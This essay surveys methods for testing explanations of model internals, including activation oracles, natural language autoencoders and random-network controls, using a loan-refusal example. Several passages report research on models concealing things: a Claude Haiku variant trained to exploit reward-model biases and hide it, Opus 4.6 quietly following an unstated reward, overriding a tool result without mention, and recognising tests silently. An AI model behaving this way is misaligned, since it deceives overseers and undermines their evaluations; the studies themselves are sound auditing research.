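*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five ways of measuring an oracle's confidence. It tested four oracles on the Taboo task, with 20 secret words and 6,000 questions per oracle. Asking the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 was useless. One oracle answered "100" almost every time and was right 22% of the time. Another gave higher ratings, on average, when it was wrong than when it was right.

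A better method was to ask each question twenty times, with some randomness in the sampling, and count how often the most common answer came back. The best method was to give the oracle the 20 possible words and compare the probabilities it assigned to them. This raised accuracy from 22–43%, depending on the oracle, to 53–65%. When these choices were ranked by probability, at least nine in ten of the top half were right. In free text, the oracles had often written generic words such as "secret" or "password" instead.

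A lender could use this method to check for factors it already suspects, such as postcode, debts or an employee's note. But the method always picks from the factors it is given, so its answer will be wrong if the real one is missing. Torrielli and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor looking for a hidden objective has neither a list of candidates nor examples to calibrate on.

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that an oracle can get worse when its training uses activations from the model it will inspect. They trained copies of the open model Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, then trained oracles on the activations of these copies. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a copy that hid a different word and 35% for those trained on a copy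 that hid the same word.

The information did reach these oracles, because a simple classifier could still find the word in their own activations, but they had learned not to report it. Bersia and Gaintseva traced much of the effect to changes in the middle layers, but did not establish the exact computation behind it. Perhaps the oracle learns to ignore a word that is present in every training example because it never helps to tell one answer from another. If so, an oracle that a lender trained on its own model could miss what the model does with every application. However, the experiment covered one fairly small model and five words, and the differences were smaller for copies that had learned to refuse questions about the secret.

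### Text that has to rebuild the activation

Researchers can train oracles only on questions whose answers they already know. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues), which Anthropic published in May 2026, describes a method without this restriction. Like a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is English text instead of a list of numbers.

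Two models do this work, and both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. At one place in the prompt, a program replaces a token's usual vector with the activation h, and the verbalizer then writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor reads this text without seeing h. It has only the layers of the original model up to the one that h came from, followed by a learned linear step that turns its final activation into a guess at h. Training minimises

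loss = average of |h − rebuilt h|²

over activations from a large collection of texts. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − loss / (average of |h − mean h|²)

The second average is the error from ignoring the text and always guessing the mean activation. If that error is 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the variance explained is 0.7. Perfect reconstruction gives 1, and doing no better than the mean gives 0.

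The reconstructor learns by regression to predict activations from the texts it receives, while the verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation h, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that let the reconstructor come closest to h. A penalty keeps its writing style close to what it was before reinforcement learning.

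The verbalizer acquires that style in a warm start. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began with plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never received an activation in place of a token. They therefore cut texts off at random points and asked another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to name the four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations at the cut-off points, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. Claude saw only the text, so the verbalizer was first trained on guesses about what a model might be thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. The variance explained was usually 0.3–0.4 after the warm start, and further training raised it to 0.6–0.8.

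The loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. If the verbalizer wrote "She keeps bees" whenever an activation encoded a missed payment, and the reconstructor learned to turn that sentence back into the right vector, the pair would get a perfect score. In some early runs without a warm start, the text degenerated into gibberish while the variance explained kept rising.

The finished versions don't seem to rely on a private code of this kind. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts or translated them into French, the reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words. But that meaning can help the reconstructor even when it is inaccurate.

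### What the descriptions helped people find

The best evidence for the method comes from early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes replied in Russian or another foreign language to a message written entirely in English. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a native Russian speaker. The descriptions referred to Russian before the message mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the eventual reply and rarely any other.

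Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that somebody had translated the prompts in some training examples into English and left the replies in the original language. They searched for such examples and found them. Anyone with access to the training data can check this finding, so it doesn't depend on trusting the verbalizer. The verbalizer supplied an idea that the researchers might not have thought to test. They point out that it would have been hard to think of the right question to ask an oracle.

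In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 used the tool but reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out the answer and used that instead of the tool's result. An attribution graph, the kind of diagram that circuit tracing produces, also showed an earlier answer ending in 91 outweighing the tool's 92.

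Researchers can also edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes. For example, Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, changed related words to match, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors. They then added the difference between the vectors to the model's activation. About half the time, the model ended its line with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit".

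That might happen only because the added vector favours words related to mice. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference, the model gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. They see this as evidence that the description captures a belief the model holds before it chooses a number.

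Šekrst and Geld suggest a weaker interpretation. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers bring a penalty. The activation then has some causal connection with the choice, but it could represent the instructions, or a leaning towards certain outputs, rather than a belief. I find this persuasive, partly because the experiment mainly tests the reconstructor, which might turn "even numbers bring a penalty" into a vector with the right effect even if the verbalizer's original description was wrong. The result was also fragile, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce the behaviour itself through Anthropic's public interface.

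They also used the method to look for cases where a model recognises a test without saying so. In one scenario, Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It declined and never mentioned a test in its written reasoning, but the description of one activation included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The researchers also sampled 50 tokens from each of many transcripts and flagged a transcript if the description for any of those tokens referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. They flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations.

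When the researchers rewrote the test questions to sound more like real requests, the share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same. This shows that the descriptions track some difference between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation encoding artificial wording or exam-question layout would pass the same checks. A model can represent "this looks like an exam question" without representing that somebody is testing it.

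Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an audit with a known answer, using a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier researchers had trained to have a hidden aim. Its training included documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model then learned to exploit 47 of them and to conceal this. The auditor, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to discover that the model was knowingly exploiting documented biases, not just that it wrote odd recipes.

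Agents with a natural language autoencoder could discover this without access to the training data, something Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had not reliably seen with earlier tools. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help; they revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea connecting them. The natural language autoencoder also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. It gave no advantage to agents that could search only the part containing the invented study, since they found the study almost immediately, and it didn't help agents find significantly more of the habits.

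The verbalizer in this audit began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its parameters already contained the Oxford study. It might have mentioned the study because the activation encoded it, or because a recipe with chocolate triggered what the verbalizer had learned in training. The difference hardly matters to an auditor who wants to know what a model has learned, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether the study influenced one particular recipe. An applicant who asks why she was refused is also asking about a single case.

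A lender would probably adapt an existing model to its own loans, and training a new verbalizer for each version is expensive. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that existing verbalizers still work to some extent on adapted models. On twelve models that had learned to hide a word, the descriptions contained the word at 14–27% of positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave the verbalizer the difference between the activations of the altered and original models, and recovered the secret word for most of the models they tried. As with the oracles, the word could not have come from the text alone.

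### How much of the text is true

Some claims in a description are easy to check because they concern the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a smaller Claude model split the descriptions for Opus 4.6 into claims and compare each one with the text. The text supported 64% of the claims about its general theme, 28% of those naming a person or other entity, and 24% of those about specific details. For instance, a description of a passage on Korean historical records correctly identified the subject but named a source the passage never mentioned.

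These proportions are bad for the applicant, because the details are what she might want to contest. A description might mention "a borrower with a poor payment history" and then three missed payments to a credit card company. If she missed one payment, on a car loan, the theme is roughly right, but the number of missed payments and the type of debt are both wrong.

Two patterns give some indication of which claims to trust. True claims turned up more often in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens, and deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. The second pattern was too weak to settle individual cases. The share of false claims also stayed roughly the same during training while the variance explained rose, although the second pattern might lead one to expect that share to fall gradually.

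Later tests on smaller models were less favourable. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. They also tested four natural language autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions had no support in the text or contradicted it.

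Yet the same descriptions contained a lot of information. When Lek and colleagues gave another language model only a description and ten possible continuations of the original text, it picked the right one at least 96% of the time. One of their examples shows how both results can be true. The source text gives the performer Jonn Hart's real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveys that the text is giving someone's real full name, but gets the name wrong, suggesting "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". The wrong names make little difference to predicting what kind of words come next.

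In a July 2026 study that Lek and colleagues cite, Zhang and Turner tested how truthful the summaries used in training need to be. They used Anthropic's code to train natural language autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B and changed the summaries that Claude wrote for the warm start. In one version, every summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to add this sentence to every description, but further training eliminated it in fewer than 100 steps. Because the sentence was always the same, it gave the reconstructor no information about the activation.

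In another version, they asked Claude to make its summaries implausible. The resulting system still explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for a control trained on Claude's best guesses. It should have done much worse if reconstruction depended on accurate descriptions. Claude Opus 4.8 checked the claims in both systems' descriptions against the original texts and judged 0.7% of the first system's claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the control's. The control's share had fallen during training from 21% after the warm start.

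Part of the explanation may be that the reconstruction depends mostly on a few accurate words. Even when Claude made things up, it usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. The final passage of a description, which deals with the last token, matters far more to the reconstruction than the others. Zhang and Turner trained one system on those final passages alone, and it still explained 0.67 of the variance. The false claims may also have helped, if Claude invented different things for different kinds of text and the reconstructor learned the pattern.

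Zhang and Turner used one small, rather old model and a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's own configuration. Their percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a verbalizer for a large Claude model is wrong. The verbalizer for Opus 4.6 made far more accurate claims than theirs, even though it explained less of the variance. But one example is enough to show that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee true descriptions, and the comparison with the Opus 4.6 verbalizer supports the same conclusion.

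The loss can also fail to reward a true statement. Lek and colleagues give an example in which an activation of length 1 is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that rules out up and down is informative, but the reconstructor still has to make a single guess. If it guesses "right", its squared error is 0 when the activation points right and 4 when it points left, which averages 2. Without the description, the same guess has possible errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2, so the loss does not reward the verbalizer for giving the information.

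They therefore changed the reconstructor's task. In their version, Flow-NLA, it receives the description and a copy of the activation blurred by random noise, and has to remove the noise. If the blurred copy could be pointing either right or up, a description that rules out "up" now helps. On all three models, this limited the growth in unsupported claims during training while keeping most of the useful information. For Gemma-3-12B, 61% of claims were still unsupported or contradicted by the text, compared with 78% under the usual method.

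Šekrst and Geld argue more generally that reconstruction tests whether a description identifies an activation, and that a description can identify something without being true of it. A loan officer who asks a colleague for "the file of the woman with three missed payments" may well get the right file even if she missed only one.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured this difference for one of the released systems. The reconstructor stood in for a human reader. It turned each candidate description into a vector and chose the description whose vector was closest to the real activation. It chose the verbalizer's own description over descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim changed to something false, it chose the original only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give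 50%. A fair number of readers would probably do no better, since a real auditor never sees the activation.

With only 35 comparisons of the second kind, the result is about one and a half standard errors above chance, so it could easily be luck. The test also counted the verbalizer's own description as the true one, though such descriptions often already contain false claims. Still, the result fits the training loss, which never requires a description to help anyone choose between two accounts of the same activation.

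### A second model to interpret

A person still has to interpret what a verbalizer produces. The text is readable immediately, but someone has to work out which parts to believe, whereas with circuits someone first has to work out what each internal feature means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and checking important findings by other methods. They did this in their own case studies, using training data, attribution graphs and altered prompts.

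The researchers also had to make many choices before they had any results to check. Each of their systems reads a single layer, and in the audit the choice of layer affected what the auditor could find. Verbalizer descriptions of a layer just before the middle of the model included reward models, while those of a layer two-thirds of the way through included only the individual biases. To count references to testing, the researchers had to decide whether a phrase like "exam format" qualified. They wrote instructions for an automatic grader, marked 186 descriptions by hand and found 97% agreement between the grader's marks and their own.

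The method also doesn't solve the problem of quantity. A description can take up to about 500 tokens, so describing every position in a 300-token application at one layer could produce 150,000 tokens of text, roughly the length of a long novel. Another language model could summarise the text, but somebody would have to check the summary too.

The verbalizer is also as opaque as the model it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given sentence, and that the verbalizer might draw inferences that go beyond what the activation contains. In their experiment on the capital of Texas, Lindsey and colleagues predicted the effect of replacing the internal features for Texas, and the model's answer could have proved them wrong. In a natural language autoencoder, the reconstructor checks the verbalizer's text, but it learns alongside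 the verbalizer and adapts to whatever the verbalizer writes. An explanation can therefore score well if the reconstructor can recover the activation from it, even if the explanation is false.

Suppose the description at "Decision:" in the refused application includes "address in a deprived area, high risk". Anyone can check the applicant's address in the application. If it is in a deprived area, the model may have encoded that fact without using it. Only an experiment, such as running the model again with a different address, can show whether that fact affected the refusal. A sentence such as "the model distrusts people from this district" would be harder to check, because neither the application nor a changed decision would show whether anything in the network amounts to distrust.

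## How should explanations be tested?

Suppose the lender writes to the applicant: "We refused you because your debts take up 45% of your income. If they had taken up less than 35%, we would have approved you. People with debts like yours often fail to repay."

Each of these sentences needs its own test. The first is about what caused the refusal, so testing it means changing the debts on the application, or the activations that represent them, and seeing whether the decision changes. The second is a prediction, which the lender can check by running the model on new applications with debts of 34% and 36%. The third is about borrowers, and no experiment on the model can settle it, because an explanation could pass the first two tests even if the model relied on something irrelevant to repayment, such as the applicant's star sign. The lender needs repayment records to test the third claim,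 and the law determines whether it may refuse people on this ground at all.

A lender that only asks the applicant whether she finds the letter convincing is testing the letter's plausibility, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued. An expert or a language model grading the letter would also test only its plausibility, unless the grader also sees how the lender's model behaves.

### Can a reader predict the model?

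Readers can help to test an explanation by using it to predict the model's output. Simulatability is how well they can do this on new inputs. In the simplest version of the test, readers see an application and an explanation and predict the decision. This version often goes wrong because the explanation reveals the decision, for instance by mentioning a refusal. In the counterfactual version, readers see an application, the decision and an explanation, and then predict what the model will decide about an altered application.

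Suppose three groups of readers make such predictions for 100 altered applications. The first group gets no explanations and predicts 70 correctly, while the second gets the real explanations and predicts 82 correctly. The third gets placebos, which are equally long and fluent letters with reasons picked at random from a list of common ones. This group predicts 81 correctly, so the content of the real explanations accounts for only one point of the 12-point gain.

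The other 11 points may arise because any letter makes people look at the application again or reminds them that lenders care about debts. The remaining one-point difference may be due to chance, since a difference like this typically varies by five or six points with 100 cases per group. It would take about 12,000 cases per group to be fairly sure that a one-point difference was real.

A high score also would not show that the explanations name the real cause. If people with certain postcodes tend to have high debts, a letter that falsely gives debt as the reason will still lead to correct predictions for most of them. To tell the effects of debt and postcode apart, the researchers would have to include applications such as one with high debts and a wealthy postcode.

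*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used the counterfactual version to compare feature attributions with models' own explanations. Three small open models answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. For each of 1,204 pairs of questions about the same passage, GPT-5-mini received a model's answer to the first question and predicted that model's answer to the second, once without an explanation of the first answer and once with one.

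For the attributions, Hong and Roth used a version of SHAP to find the sentence or word that had most influenced the answer, and put it into a fixed template such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". They also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite this evidence more fluently. The models' own explanations were either a chain of thought or reasons written after the answer. The table gives the gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points. The last column gives the results for Llama-3 when DeepSeek-R1 made the predictions instead.

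| Explanation | Llama-3 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 | Llama-3, second predictor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 | 17.9 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 3.9 |
| That sentence and its top word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 | 3.9 |
| Reasons written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Attribution rewritten fluently | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 | −0.1 |

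Chains of thought helped most with both predictors. The fluent rewriting lost nearly all the benefit of the sentence it started from, which is a warning to a lender that wants to turn scores into pleasant prose. But the result for single sentences depends heavily on the predictor, and falls from 16.9 to 3.9 with DeepSeek-R1.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from learning about the model. In the prompts that Hong and Roth published, the predictor sees both questions and the first answer but not the passage. An explanation that quotes the passage therefore supplies facts that help answer the second question, even if it reveals nothing about the model. In one of their examples, the second question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, GPT-5-mini guessed 1890. When given the chain of thought, which mentioned that the passage covered only an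 Office of Western Medicine, it correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer.

In one of two placebo-like checks, Hong and Roth replaced Llama-3's most influential sentence with a random one. The gain fell from 16.9 points to about 4.5, so it matters which sentence the predictor sees. The passage itself could still be helping, because many of the unanswerable questions closely resemble answerable ones about the same passage, and the sentence that answers one question may be unusually helpful for the other.

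In the second check, Hong and Roth used one model's chain of thought to predict another model's answers. Llama-3's chains gave a gain of 24.0 points in predicting Llama-3's own answers and an average gain of 18.2 for the other two models, Mistral and Qwen. They conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task, with a smaller part specific to the model. The model-specific part may be even smaller than they suggest, because Mistral's and Qwen's own chains gave gains of 18.4 and 22.3 points, an average of 20.3, which is only about two points more than Llama-3's chains gave for those models.

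Hong and Roth leave open how closely a language model's predictions match those of people. An experiment with people could also measure trust, by asking readers before and after they read the letter how much they would rely on the lender's model. If the real letters and the placebos raised trust by the same amount, the contents of the real letters would not have caused the rise, but a lender that measured only trust would count both as a success.

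### What a random network can seem to show

Methods that produce explanations need controls too, because they can find meaningless patterns. In the best-known warning, from neuroscience, Bennett and colleagues in 2009 put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the task, because it tested a great many spots separately and did not correct for the few that would pass by chance.

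*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. A network with random parameters has learned nothing, so researchers can run their whole analysis on one and see whether they still find an explanation. Adebayo and colleagues did this in 2018 with methods that highlight parts of a picture, and others have since done it with most kinds of explanation.

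In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into features, on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random parameters. Another language model labelled a sample of the features, and a label scored well if that model could use it to judge where in a text the feature was active. In many settings, especially with the larger models, labels for the random models scored about as well as labels for the trained ones. Scores fell close to chance only when Heap and colleagues ran a trained model on fresh noise in place of each word's vector.

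The labels for the random networks may well have been accurate. A random network scrambles the vector for "debt" in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can still find a direction for that word. Heap and colleagues found that internal features from random networks mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens, while features from later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. The lender therefore learns almost nothing about its model by finding an internal feature for the word "arrears". A feature that is also active on "I was late in March" would be better evidence that training produced it, but the usual average score doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of feature.

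Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and made part of the autoencoder random instead. In one version, each internal feature's direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting direction. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for how well labels fitted their features, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of whether researchers can use the features to precisely change the model's answers, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. So even a successful intervention doesn't show that the autoencoder has found the concepts the model uses.

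Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations out of 3,200 known directions, most of them rare. Four types of autoencoder rebuilt these activations quite well, explaining about 71% of the variance. But three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43%.

These results show that we can't use the standard scores to determine whether trained autoencoders have found anything real. The autoencoders may still have done so, since even a partly random one learns a good deal from the model's activations. In the loan case, rare concepts such as an agreed payment holiday may matter most to an individual applicant, and a good overall score gives her little assurance that the method has found them.

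### Treating an explanation as an estimate

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, which is a best guess from limited data. They should report how uncertain it is and test it against specific rivals. The simplest rival is that a random network would have given the same result. To test this, a researcher scores the explanation on the trained network, repeats the analysis on B random versions of the network, and calculates

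p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well. If none of 20 random networks does, p is 1/21, about 0.048, just below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

The paper tests this on probes, simple classifiers used to read some fact from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT were clearly better than chance at telling whether a film review was positive, but none was significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. For identifying parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random versions. A probe that reads the applicant's sex from the lender's model might likewise succeed only because the application contains "Ms", which random layers would also preserve.

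Beating random networks is a low bar, as the paper acknowledges, because several incompatible explanations may all clear it. To compare them, a researcher has to decide which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation to consider, and how to measure a wrong answer. Then

error of an explanation = average, over the questions, of the distance between the network's real answer and the answer the explanation predicts

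A question might be "What will the model decide about this application?" or "What would it decide if this activation were zero?" The researcher can use the questions to identify a single explanation only if it has a lower error than all the others considered. If several tie for the lowest error, the researcher should report all of them.

The paper's worked example of such a tie translates easily into a loan decision. A network has two internal parts, A and B, which both switch on if the application contains a missed payment. The network refuses if either part is on. One could explain its decisions by A alone, by B alone, or by both together. All three explanations predict every ordinary decision correctly. They differ once a researcher intervenes on the parts, for instance by taking an application without a missed payment and switching one part on by hand:

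| Explanation | Ordinary applications | A switched on | B switched on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A alone | correct | predicts refusal, correct | predicts approval, wrong |
| B alone | correct | predicts approval, wrong | predicts refusal, correct |
| A and B | correct | predicts refusal, correct | predicts refusal, correct |

A preference for short explanations makes things worse, because it rules out "A and B", the only complete explanation, and leaves "A" alone and "B" alone, which are equally short and equally good on ordinary applications. Someone who removed A to test its importance would also be misled, because B would keep the decision the same.

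The method does not specify which questions to ask, so a lender could still choose questions that favour the explanation it prefers. But it would have to publish the questions it chose, and an applicant's lawyer could point out what it had left out.

### What the controls cost

According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, these practices need not take much compute, even for large models. Many controls require no new training. A researcher can shuffle the labels, or give one block of the network random parameters and rerun the network. She can also resample saved activations to estimate how much the result would vary with different data.

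This is fair for probes and attributions, but less so for methods that have to train something before they can explain anything. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor to train each autoencoder. Training one on each of 20 random networks would take ten days on that processor, for a single layer. Verbalizers take more computation to train, so a full set of random controls for them may be impractical for many researchers. A control that needs less computation would be to give auditors the verbalizer's descriptions of some other text and see whether they reach the same conclusion.

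The work of finding the right interventions is the hardest to estimate. The example with A and B had only two parts to switch on. In a large network, backup routes may operate on some inputs and not others, and the paper treats finding interventions that separate them as an open problem. A lender that rents its model from another company may be unable to change activations, but it can still vary applications and use placebo letters, which require little more than running the model again.

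The paper exempts exploratory work from these requirements. This seems sensible, since the verbalizer's suggestion about why Claude was replying in Russian was useful before anyone had tested it. The researchers then found the faulty training examples, which were better evidence for that suggestion than a p-value would have been.

### Marking a model on its reasons

Checking that a model's answer is right and its rationale is good does not establish that the rationale produced the answer, as the hint experiments showed. For example, the lender's model might refuse an application that an experienced loan officer would also refuse, and give the officer's reasons, but have reached its decision in some other way.

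*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) discusses a related mistake in research that uses language models to predict and explain people's decisions. Wang separates three achievements: predicting what people choose, writing a plausible rationale for the choice, and correctly identifying what led to it. Success at the first two does not establish the third, because a system could predict a choice accurately and then write a convincing rationale without identifying what led to it.

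One of Wang's examples is research on gambles. Suppose a model correctly predicts that someone with £100 will refuse a coin toss in which she would win £110 or lose £100, and writes that she feels losses more strongly than gains. That may be the reason, or she may simply dislike risk. To find out which, a researcher could offer her the same final amounts without any losses: £100 for certain, or a coin toss for £210 or nothing. She should still refuse the toss if she dislikes risk about the final amount, but accept it if only the prospect of a loss put her off, because its average value is £105.

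Wang would credit a model with explaining a decision only if researchers specify what the explanation is supposed to identify, rule out weaker alternatives that could pass the same test, use evidence suited to that claim, and limit the conclusion to the kinds of people and tasks they studied. Wang deliberately sets no numerical threshold, because evidence that suits a claim about attention, such as eye movements, may be useless for a claim about moral judgment.

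Wang wrote this standard for another purpose, but it also makes sense for a model that explains its own decisions. One obvious rival is a second model that sees only the application and the word "refuse", and has to write reasons for the refusal. This second model has no access to how the first reached its decision. If graders give its reasons equally high marks, and readers predict the first model equally well from them, the marks reflect good writing and general knowledge of lending.

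A better test is to vary the case. Suppose the lender's model cites debts of 45% of income. A grader can make three changes, each in a separate session so that the model cannot see its earlier explanation:

- Lower the debts to 20% and leave everything else alone. If the debts were the only ground for refusal, the model should now approve.
- Change facts that the stated reason makes irrelevant, such as the postcode or an employee's note. The model should still refuse.
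- Give debts of 45% to an applicant whom the model approved. If debts at that level are enough for a refusal, the model should now refuse her.

The third change is necessary because an applicant may fail on several grounds. In the toy program with two checks, a grader who changed only the postcode would wrongly mark a true explanation as false. Even the third change tests only whether the stated reason is enough in another case, not whether it produced the decision in this one.

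As a control, the grader should also make comparable changes to facts the model didn't cite, because some applications are so borderline that almost any change would reverse the decision. If those changes reverse the decision just as often, the stated reason did not help predict what the model would do.

A model can pass all these tests without using any information about its own internal workings, as with the résumé test of Madsen and colleagues. Passing may be enough for a lender that wants to know whether it can rely on the stated reasons. But a model that passes tests about debts and personal loans may not follow its stated reasons about self-employment or mortgages, so the lender would have to test those separately.

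### Explaining the model and explaining the world

Even a faithful explanation of a model's decision describes only the model. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that scientists often forget this when they train a model on some phenomenon, find that it predicts well, and then use an explanation of the model to draw conclusions about the phenomenon. The scientists check that the model is reliable by comparing its predictions with what happened, and that the explanation is faithful by comparing it with the model. Neither check shows that the model reaches its predictions in the way the phenomenon produces its outcomes.

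Oh and Jin begin with an experiment by DeGrave and colleagues, who trained networks to detect a viral lung infection from chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images from the same sources. Highlighting methods showed that they relied partly on the edges of the images and on the markers that distinguish left from right. DeGrave and colleagues confirmed this by swapping the markers between positive and negative images, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images came from different sources, and these details revealed the source. On images from new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

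The explanation was correct about the networks, but it did not distinguish the markers from real signs of disease. People recognised the difference because they knew where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

Testing at more hospitals will not always expose such a shortcut. If sick patients lie in a different position from healthy ones at every hospital anyone can test, a network that uses position will predict as well as one that uses the lungs. To tell the networks apart, someone would have to create a case that breaks this pattern, for instance by altering an image to show diseased lungs in a patient lying in the position typical of healthy patients, which requires already knowing what diseased lungs look like.

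Oh and Jin argue that even a model that is right about every case and uses no shortcut could work differently from the phenomenon it predicts. For example, when Claude adds correctly, its answers match those of a person who carries the 1, but a perfectly faithful account of Claude's circuit would give a false picture of what that person did. So better predictions and more faithful explanations of a model are not enough on their own to explain the phenomenon.

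One reply is to build what is known about the phenomenon into the model, so that the model has to work the same way the phenomenon does. Oh and Jin answer that explaining the model then only recovers what somebody put into it. They still think explanations of models can suggest hypotheses about the world, if scientists have independent evidence or theory to judge them by. This seems right, and the X-ray case supports it, since the highlighted markers gave the researchers something specific to test.

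The last sentence of the lender's letter, that people with debts like the applicant's often fail to repay, is a claim about the world. A faithful explanation of the model can show that it relies on debts, but not that debts lead people to default, or even that the two go together outside the training data. The lender's own records can only partly test the claim, because the people it refused never had a loan to repay. Even if the records support the claim, someone still has to decide whether refusing the applicant on that basis is fair and lawful.

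### Is it enough for an explanation to be useful?

Some researchers would avoid many of these difficulties by judging an explanation only by whether it helps with a task. On this pragmatic view, a network has no single correct explanation, because a developer who wants to remove a fault and an applicant who wants a loan need different descriptions of the same model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* presents a broadly similar view, describing explanations as simplified models that help people predict and control a system.

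Verbalizer descriptions helped auditors discover a model's hidden aim, even though many details in such descriptions are false. An auditor who can check each lead against the training data does not need every sentence to be true.

The paper objects that a measure of usefulness without a control can also produce false findings. In the imagined experiment with 100 applications, the placebo letters were useful because they raised the number of correct predictions from 70 to 81. A company that compared its letters only with no letter would conclude that it had explained its model. Researchers who judge explanations by usefulness therefore still need placebos, random networks and enough cases.

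Someone also has to choose the task used to test an explanation. A lender may want fewer complaints, and a plausible but false letter explaining a loan refusal could reduce them more than a true one. The applicant wants to contest the refusal or succeed next time. If the letter gives her debts as the reason when the model refused her because of her postcode, she may spend a year paying them off, apply again from the same address, and be refused again.
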